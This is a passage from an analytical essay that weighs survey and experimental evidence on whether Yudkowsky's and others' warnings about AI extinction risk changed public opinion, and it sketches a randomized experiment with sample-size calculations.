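| Fox News video on the White House's response | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy in TIME | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article on Geoffrey Hinton | about 4 | 0.9 |

Yudkowsky's article raised the average estimate more than any other item. It increased awareness in 48% of its readers, the same as Russell and Marcus and slightly below *The Economist* at 52%. This is the most direct evidence in the dispute about whether he persuades strangers. It is better than lilly's report on four friends because the readers did not know the person asking.

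His 2-point lead over Russell and Marcus could easily be chance, however, and so could his 7-point lead over Barten and Yampolskiy. If people's changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is plausible when answers can run from 0 to 100, the margin of error on the difference between two items would be about 8 points with fifty people per item. The figures do count against the prediction that the article would put off most ordinary readers, since that should have pulled its average well below the others.

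The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets were more effective, because Fox News did worst on most measures and fewer participants trusted it. But the two TIME articles had very different effects on the extinction estimate. Barten and Yampolskiy's article was also the commenter's own work, so there is no sign that the Observatory favoured its friends. The Fox video has the same title as Fox's report on Peter Doocy's White House question, which quoted Yudkowsky. The video's effect on the average estimate was fairly large, but its effect on the median was among the smallest, which suggests that a few people with very high answers accounted for much of the effect on the average.

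One common problem doesn't arise here. GPT-4 and the open letter can't explain a change that happened between two sets of questions in one sitting. They may explain why awareness was higher to begin with. Before reading anything, 12.3% of the April participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction, compared with 6.9% in December. (The Observatory called this growth of 178%, but it is 78%.)

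The Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI* reported that, across the items, the share of April participants who said AI companies should pause for six months rose from 24% to 39%. The share who wanted the government to impose a pause if companies didn't act rose from 22% to 35%. Support for a voluntary pause was highest, at 54%, after the Russell and Marcus items. Both had argued for a six-month pause, whereas Yudkowsky had told readers that six months was far too little.

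Among Yudkowsky's readers, the stated likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause rose by an average of 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That matched the rise among Russell's viewers and exceeded every other rise the Observatory reported. But the question was whether people would vote, not how, so some of the increase could have come from readers who were horrified by the mention of airstrikes and wanted to vote against a pause.

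The survey is evidence that Yudkowsky was persuasive. It does not show whether he harmed the credibility of AI risk, because the Observatory did not ask people what they thought of him or whether they would now trust another researcher who warned about AI.

### An evening at Harvard

Nate Soares spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, who did not speak at the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and moderated the event, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

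About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that nobody interfered much with AI companies. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range in the second survey, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

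People who knew less about the subject were more likely to change their estimates. Of the 15 who had heard a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that two people are too few to establish that experts react badly. The result for newcomers is more useful, because forum regulars had spent three years guessing how newcomers would react.

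These newcomers were unusual, though, because they had chosen to attend a talk with "Everyone Dies" in the title. People who found the title ridiculous would have stayed at home. The audience's average estimate was already about 50% before the talk, while AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% in answer to a similar question without the assumption about companies.

This survey also had no control group, and a speaker who had just made the argument helped write up the results. The survey was anonymous, which reduced the pressure to please him. A bigger problem may be that 40 people answered before the talk but not after it. If 23 of them had become less worried, that would have cancelled out the net gain of 23 people. It seems unlikely that so many did, but people who dislike a talk are more likely to leave early.

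*Please Be Serious* proposed that Soares do the speaking instead of Yudkowsky. The Harvard survey is mildly encouraging for that plan, since an interested audience moved towards Soares's view, but it can't establish that he did better than Yudkowsky would have in his place.

### Who speaks, and in what tone

The closest thing to a comparison of messengers was a study of experts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics, and randomly assigned each to read one of four passages. Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, explained fears about alignment. The computer scientist Bill Joy warned mostly about other technologies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*, told a vivid story about the near future. The fourth passage, from *Wired*, was about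 AI but did not mention extinction, so it served as a baseline.

The experts found Russell's passage the most convincing, but nobody's views changed much, and Field found no statistically significant difference between the four groups. The small changes fit Herd's belief that experts are harder to persuade than laypeople, and Russell's higher rating fits Herd's advice about calm speakers. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so Field could have detected only a very large effect. The passages also made different arguments, and Russell's fame as a scientist may have helped him as much as his tone.

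Other results from Field's survey give some support to the LessWrong reader who wished Yudkowsky had explained convergent instrumental goals to Fridman's audience. Some 63% of the experts had never heard of the idea or had only heard its name. Those who knew it better were somewhat less likely to say that others exaggerate catastrophic risks. But people who already worry are also more likely to read about the idea, so this doesn't show that explaining it makes people worry. Field's response rate was about 10%, and experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

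A newer experiment suggests that content matters more than some choices of wording. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned Americans to read different packets of articles, and kept 815 who passed a reading test. Most packets explained AI neutrally. Some of these used human-sounding language, such as saying that a model "thinks", and others avoided it. The difference in language had little or no effect on most answers.

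Hou and colleagues' fifth packet, "Doomsday", contained published warnings about catastrophic risks. The 97 people who read it came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was very strong. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if there was an effect than if there was none (a measure called the Bayes factor). The study was inconclusive on whether the packet changed readers' views about humans losing control of AI, the belief closest to Yudkowsky's argument. The researchers used different questions before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect.

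The experiment doesn't test Herd's theory that condescension turns people into opponents, because its text called a machine a thinker but didn't call the machine's defenders fools. It does show that a frightening text can change some opinions of AI, but not all, in under an hour.

In a pilot study, Noah C. Wilson gave people a gentler, three-minute explanation of superintelligence based on an example by Ajeya Cotra, whom Yudkowsky had recommended to the Bankless hosts as a clearer explainer. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. This gives some support to critics who wanted a short case without jargon. But Wilson used a single article, so his study doesn't show whether Cotra's version works better than Yudkowsky's.

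### Does worry lead to action?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim against campaigning on extinction. They argue that three years of prominent warnings have not produced a lasting public movement, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They think people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They give "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as an example of a message people are likely to notice and then dismiss.

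An October 2025 survey tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk came last overall, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

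This is good evidence about which theme people prefer when they have to choose, but much weaker evidence that talking about extinction fails. A forced choice produces a ranking, so one theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people to sign a petition. Nobody in the test signed anything. Trippenbach and colleagues also compared extinction with other AI harms, so we can't tell from their results whether a politer or better-known speaker would have helped.

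Their claim about the lack of a movement rests partly on Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low, and searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots. They admit that searches are a limited measure and that nobody has tested their psychological explanations on AI directly. They also can't say how much public pressure there would have been without the warnings. A small movement can also matter if its members are unusually active or influential.

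Still, their finding is compatible with the Observatory's. Yudkowsky's article could raise a reader's p(doom) by 11 points and leave that person more likely to phone a legislator about jobs. Forum users mostly argued about belief and assumed that action would follow.

Some critics also feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from other problems, as the technopanic paper claimed it had. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) concluded that it doesn't. So campaigners may not have to choose between the two subjects as strictly as Trippenbach and colleagues imply.

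### National polls

Many Americans were already worried about AI before Yudkowsky's 2023 podcasts. In a 2015 Monmouth University poll, included in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), 44% said they were worried about AI as a threat to human existence. When Monmouth repeated the question in January 2023, a month before the Bankless interview, 55% said so.

Later in 2023, pollsters got higher or lower numbers depending on how they asked. In July, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters about the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares note that 70% agreed. The AI Policy Institute reported in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023) that 83% of voters thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe and 72% wanted to slow it down. The institute campaigns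 for regulation, so it had reason to publicize such figures, although YouGov did the polling.

Rethink Priorities' *AI surveys* asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, and only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. Also, 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, while 31% expected the reverse. These answers don't contradict the YouGov polls, because people can agree that AI risk deserves attention without ranking it above nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction.

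The pattern had not changed much by 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, a share that had held steady. In a June survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 71% of Americans worried about AI permanently putting too many people out of work. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed with the extinction statement, so an educated audience could be much less receptive than voters as a whole.

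National polls could hardly detect Yudkowsky's influence. Admirers and critics can both quote these figures, either to say that the public took the danger seriously after hearing from him or that it never became a priority. But if two million of the roughly 260 million American adults heard him in 2023, and all of them changed their minds in the same direction, the national figure would move by less than one percentage point, which is within the margin of error of about three points for a poll of 1,001 people.

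### How critics can outnumber converts

Selection effects make forum comments an even worse guide than polls. The following numbers are invented, as an illustration. An interview has 1,000 listeners, wins over 100 and puts off 60. The net effect is 40 people in its favour, assuming that none of them would have changed their minds anyway. Now suppose that 3% of the people it won over write a comment, and 10% of those it put off:

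- supporters who comment: 100 × 0.03 = 3
- critics who comment: 60 × 0.10 = 6

A reader who sees six complaints and three compliments in the thread will conclude that the interview was a disaster, unless they know that critics were more than three times as likely as supporters to comment. Nobody knew how the commenting rates of critics and supporters compared in any of the threads about Yudkowsky.

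The bias could just as easily be in the opposite direction if converts were more likely to comment. The same problem affects the r/samharris poll and the Reddit comments on Fridman's interview. Collecting more comments wouldn't remove the bias, because the ratio would stay the same.

### An experiment on one speaker

Random assignment would solve this problem, since the researcher would decide who hears what and would ask everyone the same questions. To isolate Yudkowsky's effect, a researcher could randomly assign people to three groups. One would watch him, another would watch a different advocate make the same case at the same length, and the third would watch something unrelated to AI. Yudkowsky's TED talk would be practical to use because it is only about six minutes long.

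Comparing his group with the group shown the unrelated video would measure his net effect on persuasion, and comparing it with the other advocate's group would test whether the critics were right to want a calmer guest. The researcher would need to include everyone in the results, even people who stopped watching, or the most irritated viewers would be left out.

Everyone would then give a p(doom) and say what they wanted governments to do. The researcher could also show all three groups a short statement by a moderate AI safety researcher and ask how credible she seemed. If Yudkowsky's viewers trusted her less than the others did, that would give some support to the fear of guilt by association. If they trusted her more, that would be a positive radical flank effect from extreme words alone, which the earlier experiments on protest movements did not find. Asking again a few months later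 would show which effects lasted.

Such an experiment would have to be large. As another illustration, suppose that 50% of the control group consider extinction from AI a serious risk, and that hearing Yudkowsky raises this to 52%. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

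*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48] ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,800.

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Three groups would need about 29,400 people. If 30% of them ignored the follow-up survey, the researcher would need to start with 14,000 in each group, or 42,000 in all. By the same formula, with fifty people per group, the number who saw each Observatory item, a researcher could reliably detect a rise from 50% only if it reached about 76%.

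A researcher could use fewer people by asking each for a numerical p(doom) before and after, because the first answer helps predict the second. Detecting a larger effect would also take far fewer people, about 1,600 in each group for a 5-point rise. But a 2-point change matters when the audience is in the millions, and both camps could have missed a change that small.

The researcher could test Herd's theory by adding versions in which the same actor reads the same script respectfully or with contempt. That would separate the effect of tone from the effects of fame and the argument itself, but the speaker would not be Yudkowsky. The experiment also couldn't easily recreate the spring of 2023, because many people have now heard of AI extinction risk from other sources, and some already have an opinion of Yudkowsky.

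Even a very large experiment on the public would miss some of the people who mattered most. Congress has far fewer members than the 9,800 people each group would need, and senior AI researchers rarely agree to watch assigned videos. A survey of viewers also can't measure Yudkowsky's reputation among officials who never watched him but heard about him from others.
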